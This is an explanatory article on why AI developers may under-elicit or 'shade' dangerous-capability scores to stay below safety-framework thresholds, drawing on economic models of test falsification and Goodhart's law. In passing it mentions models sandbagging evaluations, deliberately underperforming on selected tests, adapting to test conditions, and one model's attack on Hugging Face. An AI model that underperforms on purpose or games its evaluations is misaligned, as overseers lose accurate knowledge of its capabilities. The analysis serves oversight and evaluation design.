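# Incentives to stay below score thresholds that carry costly obligations

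## Score thresholds and the obligations attached to them

Companies that build frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, test them for dangerous abilities before release. Many of these companies have also promised in writing to take extra precautions once a model can do certain things, such as guide a person with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon. The precautions begin at a threshold, a level of some measured quantity above which a firm takes on duties it did not have below it. Car makers and banks have been subject to such thresholds for decades. Thresholds for AI are newer, and they are unusual in that the developer usually sets the threshold, runs the test, and pays for the extra precautions if the result crosses it.

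### Testing a model for dangerous abilities

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The evaluations that bear on safety thresholds mostly concern biology, cyber attacks and the automation of AI research. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes methods that require very different amounts of effort. In the simplest, a developer runs standard question sets and compares the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, the developer can often skip the more demanding tests. Otherwise, experts identify a skill that they think novices lack and would need to cause real harm (the usual example is laboratory technique), and test whether the model supplies it. The most demanding method simulates a large part of an attack.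 Novices attempt a core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and the difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Real assessments often mix these methods or run them side by side.

A score depends on the tester as well as on the model. A model that fails a hard question at first may succeed if the tester lets it reason at length, gives it a search tool, allows ten attempts or trains it a little further on similar problems. Researchers use the term elicitation for this work of bringing out a model's best performance in a test. Under-elicitation is measured performance below what reasonable effort would have brought out, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer may cause it unintentionally by training a model to decline questions about pathogens. The model will then do badly on a pathogen test even if it could have produced the answers, and the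 Forum counts checking for such refusals as good practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and techniques may turn up later.

Developer sandbagging occurs when a developer arranges for its model to perform poorly because a low score benefits the developer. In this field, "sandbagging" alone usually means that a model underperforms in tests without anyone at the company wanting it to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, lists this second problem among the risks it studies. OpenAI plans either to find elicitation that overcomes the problem or to assume a conservative upper bound on the true result.

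The developer also has to choose which version to test. Training produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and the one tested may differ from the one customers get. The developer publishes the results in a system card, a report released with the model.

### How a result becomes a duty

Developers link scores to obligations through safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. To set a threshold, developers mostly start with a catastrophe, describe how it could happen, and ask what a model would have to be able to do to make that possible. Evaluations then provide evidence of whether a given model has reached the threshold.

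The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels, which apply separately in three areas. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

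| Area | High | What High requires | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | The same, plus safeguards against the model itself acting against its developer's intentions, for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a general goal |
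| AI self-improvement | Equals a very good mid-career research engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Strong security | Fully automates AI research, with one indicator being a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

At the Critical level, every row has the same instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard. A firm with its protections ready can therefore release a High model, but in the 2025 text OpenAI had not yet specified what would allow work on a Critical model to continue. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document.

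The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's capability thresholds, or if the model had passed one and a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), was in place. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

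Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February and described the policy as voluntary. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the new version abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July, devotes much of its space to Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers, and to outside review of them. The policy still uses thresholds, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August records updated ones for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

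Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, which *Common Elements* quotes, defines such a level as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path if nobody mitigates the risk. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The first level for weapons applies when a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm "at severe scale". No test measures expected harm directly, so somebody has to estimate it from results that measure something narrower.

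### What a crossing costs

Some of the obligations require engineering work. A developer whose model crosses a misuse threshold has to build and run safeguards such as automated classifiers, human review and investigations of suspicious users. It also has to show that they work, which OpenAI does in a Safeguards Report. The safeguards can be expensive to run. In August 2026, as OpenAI's Astra model neared the Critical level for cyber attack, the company introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

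Security duties start earlier, while the model is still in development. The measures OpenAI describes for unreleased models include encrypting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), requiring several people to approve access, and keeping detailed logs. Each makes work slightly harder for the company's own researchers. Restricting a model's strongest functions to vetted customers reduces revenue, because the developer forgoes what everyone else would have paid for them.

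Delay may well hurt more than any of this. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said of the August requirements that however long training runs took to meet them, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Work on Astra had stopped until it could meet the stricter security requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, was also on hold. OpenAI was also responding to a recent attack by one of its models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of the delay was due to the threshold.

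The most extreme obligation is to stop deployment or development. *Common Elements* finds that nine of the twelve policies set conditions for stopping deployment and eight set conditions for stopping development.

How much a developer loses by delaying or halting work depends on what rivals do in the meantime. OpenAI has said that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models even though this hurt its competitive position and it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the company's proposals for capability limits. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming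 that the risks have changed and announcing the adjustment publicly.

Economists call a threshold a notch when crossing it raises a firm's total cost in one step instead of gradually. OpenAI's High level looks much like a notch, because none of the High safeguards are required until a model crosses it, and then the full set for that model's area applies at once.

### Who decides, and whether the line is a number

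Developers do most of the measuring. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the staff who assess a model and the staff who build it, which helps with objectivity, but both groups still work for the same company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

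Outside organisations have a growing but limited part in this. In November 2026 OpenAI named four that would get deep access to its internal models and systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks as concerning alignment and monitoring, including whether a model could covertly work against its developer's intentions. None of the four is responsible for deciding whether a model is High or Critical.

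Few frameworks use a plain number as the threshold, so that duties begin at, say, 60% on a named test. *Common Elements* singles out xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. Of the nine developers with capability thresholds, they are also the only two missing from its list of policies that commit to full elicitation. The combination is a concern because a numerical threshold is only as reliable as the effort put into eliciting the score. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility.

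OpenAI combines the two approaches. It fixes certain performance levels in advance, but reaching them only indicates that a model may have crossed a threshold. The decision on whether it has "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the evaluations were. The 2025 framework does not discuss the details of the evaluations, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, so its readers could not have reconstructed that judgement.

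Discretion can work against a developer's financial interest. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule out that they had. It did so with Astra, concluding from evaluations and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic relied even less on scores in November 2026, when it declared that it had met a threshold for AI-assisted research, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A low score on a current model would not have blocked that finding. But the same discretion lets a company discount a high score as the product of a flawed test, and outsiders would have little to check the decision against.

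OpenAI's leaders have since proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that the values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so third parties cannot verify them. A fixed number would settle what a given score means, but the company would still control how it produces the score.

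### Campbell, Goodhart and the value of a low score

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in a 1976 paper that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He gave the example of school tests. Scores are a useful measure of what pupils have learned under ordinary teaching, but once they become the goal, they lose that value and the teaching suffers too.

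Charles Goodhart, a British economist, had made a different point in 1975, in an article on monetary policy. "Any observed statistical regularity", he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Suppose a central bank notices that the money supply and spending have moved together for years, and tries to steer spending by controlling the money supply. Banks and borrowers adapt, and the old relation comes apart. Nobody in this story has to cheat. (The popular version, about a measure that becomes a target, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997.)

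A biology evaluation shows why the difference matters. Across past models, scores on a set of virology questions might have tracked how much real help the models gave to novices. A developer facing a threshold then removes virology papers from its training data in good faith, and the score falls. If the finished model can look up the same papers online, it may be nearly as dangerous as before, and the score no longer tracks the danger, which is Goodhart's problem. Campbell's problem would arise if the evaluation team got less time because its findings trigger obligations, or learned which results its managers would rather not see. The score would then mislead, and the company would also lose an honest testing process that it needed for its own decisions.

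People usually invoke both laws when someone is trying to raise a number, as AI developers ordinarily are. A high score on a coding or mathematics benchmark helps sell a model, so the developer looks for the best prompts and tools, and under-elicitation costs it money. On a dangerous-capability test, the developer benefits from a low score, because it avoids safeguards, delay and perhaps a halt. One way to get a low score is to put less effort into eliciting the capability. Market pressure doesn't correct this, since few customers will complain if a model underperforms at designing pathogens.

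The developer wants high scores on the benchmarks it advertises and low scores on the tests that trigger obligations, but the two tend to move together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring general skills such as mathematical reasoning and scientific understanding because they correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields. An unexpectedly wide gap between the two sets of scores would therefore be a reason for an outsider to look closer, although successful filtering of the training data could produce the same gap.

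## When staying below a threshold pays

A developer's incentive to keep a score down depends on how the cost of the obligation rises with the score. Suppose a safety framework sets a threshold of 60 points on a biology test, and crossing it costs the developer $40 million in safeguards and delay. (These figures, and those in the later examples about AI developers, are invented.) A model that scores 59 adds no cost, while a model that scores 61 adds the same $40 million as one that scores 75. When the cost jumps at the threshold like this, which is called a notch, the incentive is strongest for a developer whose model is slightly above the threshold, because it can save the full $40 million by lowering the score a few points.

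If the duties instead grew gradually, adding $1 million for each point above 60, a developer at 65 would owe $5 million. Removing a point would save the developer $1 million, so if doing that cost $2 million, it would be better to leave the score alone. Under the notch, the same developer would spend $10 million to remove five points and save $40 million. Economists who suspect this kind of response look for bunching just below the threshold.

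Some duties, such as halting a training run, are all-or-nothing. Others could grow gradually with the score. As it rises, a developer might monitor users more closely or give fewer customers access to the model's strongest functions.

### What the developer weighs

To shade a score, as the word is used here, is to bring the measured result down to the line when full elicitation would have put it above. Let d be the number of points by which the fully elicited score exceeds the threshold. A developer that cares only about money gains by shading when

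C − V > k·d + q·F

C is the cost of the obligation, and V is the commercial value of showing the high score, which the developer gives up by hiding it. Each point of shading costs k. The chance of detection is q, and F is the resulting penalty, whether a fine, lost contracts or a damaged reputation. Multiplying q by F treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million as the same as a certain loss of $10 million. Rearranging the terms shows that shading pays when d, the number of points shaded, is smaller than (C − V − q·F)/k.

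| Invented case ($ millions) | C | V | k | q | F | Shading pays up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 15 points above the line |
| Detection more likely | 40 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 100 | Never |
| High score worth something | 40 | 25 | 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 2.5 points |
| Heavier obligation | 60 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 25 points |
| Shading costs nothing | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 100 | Any distance |

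In the starting case, the developer saves 40 and expects to lose 10 in penalties, which leaves 30 to spend on shading at 2 a point. If the chance of detection rises to 0.4, the expected penalty rises to 40 and leaves nothing to spend on shading. With the starting chance of detection, a commercial value of 25 leaves 5 to spend, so shading still pays for a model just over the threshold.

Stronger safeguards may be worth having, but if the checks on scores don't change, the heavier obligation widens the range over which shading is worthwhile from 15 points to 25. A larger penalty could offset this, since quadrupling the penalty has the same effect in the model as quadrupling the chance of detection. But most safety frameworks are voluntary, and a company that breaks its own policy may face little beyond embarrassment.

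The last row may be the closest to AI. Changing how a physical product performs in a test usually takes engineering work, but a developer that elicits a model's capabilities less thoroughly saves staff time and computing, so k could be zero or even negative. The developer would then be as tempted to shade the score of a model far above the line as that of one just over it, except that large gaps are probably easier to detect. If every point of shading adds two percentage points to the chance of detection, starting from zero, each point adds 2 to the expected penalty. Shading is then worthwhile up to 20 points above the line when k is zero, and up to 10 when k is 2.

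### Who pays, who calculates

V is probably a weak restraint, because a developer can still advertise its general scores while reporting a low score on a dangerous-capability test (a hazard score). Cyber security is an exception, since companies will pay for a model that is good at finding flaws in their own software. A developer that lowers its hazard score by removing knowledge from the model loses whatever that knowledge was worth to customers, while one that lowers it through weak testing keeps the product intact. A wide gap between general and hazard scores would restrain the developer only by raising q, which requires someone outside the company to compare the two.

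C includes only what the developer pays, and safeguards mostly benefit other people. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Accidents cost those firms money, but the provider profits from making the model safer only through the access fees it negotiates with them. Those fees don't return the full benefit, so the provider may invest too little in safety. The analysis covers lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. The shortfall could well be larger for catastrophic risks, because most victims of an engineered epidemic would not be customers of the provider or the firms.

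The inequality also treats the developer as a single decision-maker, but the people who run the tests may have taken the job because they fear what the models could do. The calculation can include discomfort with lying. If shading would drive out staff whom the company values at $30 million, that loss cancels all the gain left in the starting case, and shading never pays. But someone who believes that their company is more careful than its rivals may think a delay would make the world less safe, and may accept a weak test without guilt.

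A score can also come out too low without anyone deciding to shade it. A team with a release date to meet might respond to a high hazard score by holding meetings, rechecking the data and searching for bugs, but put a low score straight into the report. It will then find most of the errors that pushed scores up and miss many of those that pushed them down, so the result resembles shading even though every correction is honest. A larger F does little to prevent this, because people who don't think they are doing anything wrong have no reason to fear the penalty.

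Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) write in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that developers can build a system to behave differently under test, but that models can also adapt to test conditions without any human directing them. Most of their AI examples concern scores that are too high, for instance because benchmark questions leaked into training data, so they are weaker evidence about scores that are too low.

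### Selection error and adversarial gaming

Goodhart's law applies to teams that cheat and to honest ones. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can stop tracking what it stands for. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and permits whatever scores above a cut-off on M. A hazard test works in the opposite direction, because a low score frees a developer from extra duties.

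The regressional variant needs nothing more than an imperfect measurement:

M = G + noise

If a model's true score is 62, the threshold is 60, and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 3 points, about one test in four will put the model below the threshold by chance. Because some models score below the threshold this way, the models that do so are, as a group, a little more capable than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

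How much harm it does depends on how the errors in M are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution, where very large errors almost never occur. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are common enough to dominate the extremes, and among the top values of M a higher score goes with a lower G. On a test that rewards low scores, this result applies in reverse at the bottom of the range, so the very lowest hazard scores may belong to some of the more dangerous models. For example, if a capable model scores close to zero because it refuses every question about pathogens, its score contains an error of that size.

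Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those where people observed the relation between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Evaluators may have learned what an AI model's virology score implies from models whose general and specialised skills rose together. A model with excellent general reasoning and little virology in its training data is unlike those models.

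In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to track. For example, if a regulator uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills, the windmills may change the wind and make the map inaccurate. Similarly, filtering virology papers out of a model's training data can break the link between its score on a virology test and what the test is meant to measure.

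Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. One version, the cobra effect, is named after a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them for the reward. Thresholds also create a new motive, because a developer had little reason to want a low virology score until high scores began to trigger obligations.

An adversary often exploits the other three variants. Suppose the developer of the model at 62 has four equally capable versions and tests each once. The chance that at least one scores below 60 is about 69%, compared with 25% for a single test. The developer hasn't manipulated the noise, but it has gamed the test if it releases a version that scored below 60 and reports only that score.

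Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme separates the regulator from the agent, but a developer with its own safety framework is both. When such a developer filters training data, the error is causal if it meant to make the model safer and misjudged the effect, and the gaming is adversarial if it meant to escape an obligation. An outsider sees the same filter and the same score either way, but can learn more from the direction of the errors over many tests. Chance pushes scores up about as often as down, so if an independent body retested every model, the average difference from honest first scores would be near zero. If developers had systematically shaded their scores down, the retests would come out higher. Even then, the retester couldn't tell a deliberate cheat from a team that checks only its high scores. Retesting only the models that passed by scoring below the threshold would be more misleading,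 because their scores would come out somewhat higher on average even if every developer were honest.

### Designing a test that firms can falsify

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study how best to design a test when the firm being tested can secretly alter what goes into it. In one of their examples, car emissions, the regulator wants to approve every car that meets the true standard, set at zero, and reject the rest. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can make a car in state s look like a car in state t at a cost of γc(t|s), which grows with the distance between the two states. A higher γ raises the cost of all falsification.

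If the regulator simply passes every car that tests at zero or better, manufacturers just short of the standard will fake the difference. When faking is expensive enough, Perez-Richet and Skreta's solution is to raise the pass mark to a stricter level ŝ, chosen so that

γc(ŝ|0) = 1

If a manufacturer's car exactly meets the true standard, faking a score at the pass mark, ŝ, would cost as much as approval is worth. Manufacturers below the standard would have to spend more than that, so they don't try. Those between the true standard and the pass mark do fake their scores, and the regulator lets them because it wants their cars approved anyway. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that every optimal test involves it.

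In the table's starting case, if real danger begins at 60 points, the test's threshold should be 45. A developer at 61 would have to lower its score by 16 points to avoid the obligation. That would cost 42, including the expected penalty, and save 40, so the developer accepts the obligation. A developer at 50 lowers its score by five points and avoids duties that its model didn't warrant.

No safety framework could sensibly adopt this as it stands, because it relies on developers of safe models to cheat, and a developer that refused would pay for safeguards it didn't need. A framework can still apply the more modest lesson that duties should begin some way below the level at which danger begins, and further below if developers can easily shade their scores. Anthropic's 2025 policy left a margin of this general kind below its capability thresholds.

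When faking is cheap enough (low γ), no pass mark sorts every car correctly. In one of Perez-Richet and Skreta's illustrations, true states run from −3 to 2. With γ at 2, a pass mark of 1 sorts every car correctly. With γ at 1.3, the regulator has to set the mark at the top of the scale and still approve a car just short of the standard about 13% of the time, so that its manufacturer has less to gain by faking. With γ at 1, it also has to reject a fifth of the cars that comply. If faking costs nothing, the test is useless, and the regulator can only approve or reject all cars based on its prior beliefs.

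This result is troubling for tests in which less effort produces a lower score. The model's remedy is to detect falsification, so that the regulator can see how much has occurred and discount the result accordingly. Detection helps most when faking is easy. For a hazard test, this would mean crediting a low score only if the evaluator could also see how hard the developer had tried to raise it.

### Higher stakes and less informative scores

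Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that the regulator knows how much falsification costs. In practice some firms are better at it than others, or more willing, and outsiders can't tell which. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study this situation. Each firm has a natural score η, the one it would show if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability γ. (A high γ now makes manipulation cheaper, the reverse of its role in the emissions model.) In the leading example, which Frankel and Kartik (2020), in slides for *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, set out, the firm chooses the score x that maximises

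s·η̂(x) − (x − η)²/γ

Here η̂(x) is an observer's estimate of the natural score after seeing x, and s is the stakes, or how much the firm gains from a more favorable estimate. The second term is the cost of moving away from the natural score. If every firm had the same gaming ability, all would move by the same amount and the observer could subtract it. Because abilities differ, a good score may come from a good firm or from a skilled gamer. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that as the stakes rise, scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural score.

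On a hazard test, lower scores are better. Suppose one developer's model would score 70 without shading and another's would score 62. If the first developer can shade its score by 15 points and the second by only 2, they report 55 and 60, and the more dangerous model looks safer. A heavier obligation therefore widens the range of scores at which developers benefit from shading, and it can also make the scores less useful for deciding who should bear the obligation.

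High stakes can make test scores more informative. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper, compares similar students in Brazil who took the same test either as a low-stakes check on schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for leading universities. The high-stakes scores predicted college outcomes better, even though the gap between rich and poor students was wider, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing more. Test preparation may be correlated with whatever helps students at university. High stakes also give students a reason to try hard, whereas a developer facing obligations has a reason to try less, so the finding gives little reassurance about hazard tests.

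Frankel and Kartik (2019), in their paper on manipulable data, ask how a decision-maker should respond to scores muddled by manipulation. They compare linear rules, in which the decision moves by β for each point of the score and firms manipulate in proportion to β. In their illustration, a decision-maker who ignores manipulation sets β at 1. If firms repeatedly adapt and the decision-maker re-estimates each time, β settles at 0.7. The best β is lower still, perhaps 0.6, even though the less manipulated data it produces would seem to justify 0.75. Setting β slightly below 0.7 does almost no damage by misweighting the score, and it reduces manipulation, which makes every score more informative.

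A notch is about as far from a flat rule as possible, because a single point at the line decides the whole obligation. This gives some support to replacing steps with slopes, as bank regulators have done in places. But Frankel and Kartik derive their result only for straight-line rules, and they concede in their slides that other shapes typically do better. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, a hard step at the stricter pass mark sorts firms perfectly when faking is expensive and the regulator knows its cost. The case for a slope is stronger where developers differ in ways outsiders can't observe, which seems more realistic for AI companies and their elicitation.

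A flatter rule also works only if the decision-maker commits to it. Once the scores are in, the decision-maker will see that they deserve more weight than the rule gives them, and will be tempted to change the rule. If firms expect that change, they will go back to gaming the scores. A government can bind itself by law, at least for a while, but a company that writes its own safety framework can revise it at any time.

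## How hard a developer tries to find a capability

If a model writes a working computer exploit during a test, it can write exploits. A failure is less informative, because the model may lack the skill, or the tester may have stopped it too early, withheld a tool it needed or written a confusing prompt. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, unless the model cheated or had seen the answers. The gap between the score and the model's best performance depends on the tester's effort.

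### Choices that raise or lower a score

To keep refusals from lowering a score, a tester can use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which follows instructions without refusing, instead of the released one. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it ran its cyber tests on both versions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, compared seven developers' reports that year and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI described testing a version without safeguards. Three of the other five had reported no tests for dangerous capabilities.

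Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that helpful-only training probably removes a model's general reluctance to help with harmful tasks, as long as the training includes some of those tasks. But it may not stop a model from deliberately underperforming on only a few important tests.

A tester can also train the model further on problems like those in the test. A former OpenAI employee argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate the risks because they don't test versions trained for a specific dangerous task. Only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and there was limited evidence that it had done it. The Future of Life Institute's comparison found no report of such training at OpenAI or Anthropic. A commenter on the post, who had helped to start this kind of testing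 in 2022, recalled that everyone agreed then that fine-tuning would come eventually.

Extra training may teach a model a skill instead of revealing one it already had. It can also understate the model's abilities if it consists of imitating people. On one set of research tasks, according to Redwood, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so copying the humans might have made the agents worse.

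Test results also depend on the tools and agent software a model is given. Agent software, often called a scaffold, lets a model run commands, keep notes and check its own work. In a footnote to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had become significantly better at the company's cyber challenges since it first published results, and attributed the change to later training and a better scaffold. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of Big Sleep, which Google DeepMind built by connecting a language model to a code browser and a debugger. They credit it as the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw.

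A model may fail for trivial reasons, such as giving a correct solution in the wrong format or giving up early when a real user would have told it to carry on. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reran every attempt that had hit a time limit on a single response. Anthropic reported studying failed attempts at its AI research tasks and rewriting its prompts to address the failures.

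Google's checks on its cyber tests were less likely to catch failures of this kind. For each environment, staff examined at least one successful attempt if there was one, and otherwise an unsuccessful one. That is a sensible way to catch cheating, but staff might not have noticed if a model succeeded once and then failed several times because of a formatting error. On its AI research tasks, Google looked at the best, median and worst attempts.

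### Ten attempts instead of one

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 15% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.15)ⁿ

If a model has a 15% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that it fails all ten of ten attempts is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so it succeeds at least once about 80% of the time. It can therefore score 15% or 80%, depending on how many attempts the tester allows.

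Independence is a strong assumption when the 15% is an average over many tasks. A model that always solves the same 15% of tasks and never solves the rest will still score 15% after ten attempts. The formula is more reliable for repeated attempts at a single task. In an Anthropic test of removing near-duplicate entries from a file, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, which was below the company's 20% threshold. But at that rate, ten fresh attempts would include at least one success about 76% of the time.

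Extra attempts are most useful to someone who can tell which one worked. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted the best one. The resulting scores ranged from 1.11 times the first-submission score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, to 1.71 times on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. On the exam, repeated submission added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when they didn't.

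A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked. A novice with ten laboratory protocols from a model may not know which is right, and could need weeks to try each one. Ten attempts may therefore be too few for a realistic cyber test and too many for a biological one. According to the Future of Life Institute, in 2025 Anthropic allowed up to 30 attempts on cyber challenges and OpenAI allowed 12, but OpenAI often allowed only one on tests of AI self-improvement. The reason is unclear, since a company automating its own research could run a task many times and keep the best result.

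### Two disputed scores from 2025

Two results on RE-Bench show how much a model's score can depend on the testing method. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from the non-profit METR that take a skilled person several hours. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the starting solution it was given, and a score of 1 means it matched a human expert.

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on modified versions of four of the tasks and reported an average score of 0.24. An outside review later that year compared this with the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), which had scored 0.21 on the same subset when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. Changing the tester seemed to affect the score about ten times as much as changing the model. Some of the gap may have come from the tasks themselves, and Anthropic had warned in the system card that differences in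 infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's. But if the infrastructure lowered the model's score, that score was still a poor guide to what the model could do elsewhere.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In May 2025 it recalculated the score using METR's method, which gives the model several attempts, and reported 0.73 in the updated model card. (The outside review put it at about 0.72.) The updated card still described the model as achieving roughly 10–30% of expert performance, and Google still judged that the model had reached none of the company's AI research thresholds.

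That conclusion may well have been right, because a score of 0.73 is below the expert level and RE-Bench covers only some of the skills AI research requires. But Google relied on the model's poor median performance, when its best attempts were arguably more relevant. Both cases are now dated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which draws on METR's test logs, reports a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6. That figure uses a pass/fail scale, so it isn't comparable with the 2025 scores.

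### What a larger budget buys

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short fragments of words, and testers usually limit how many a model may use. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 with much higher limits than usual.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
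| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference. AISI thinks a larger budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

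Cyber attack is such a field, and high scores in it also trigger obligations. All ten models that AISI ran on its suite of short cyber tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. In another AISI test, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

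AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which here means the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For the best models on AISI's cyber suite, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models benefit more from the extra tokens, so a token budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small to show what this year's can do. Over the past year, the horizon has grown about 60% faster with the larger budget than with the smaller one. A developer that keeps its test settings fixed to make scores comparable may therefore underestimate how quickly its models are approaching a threshold.

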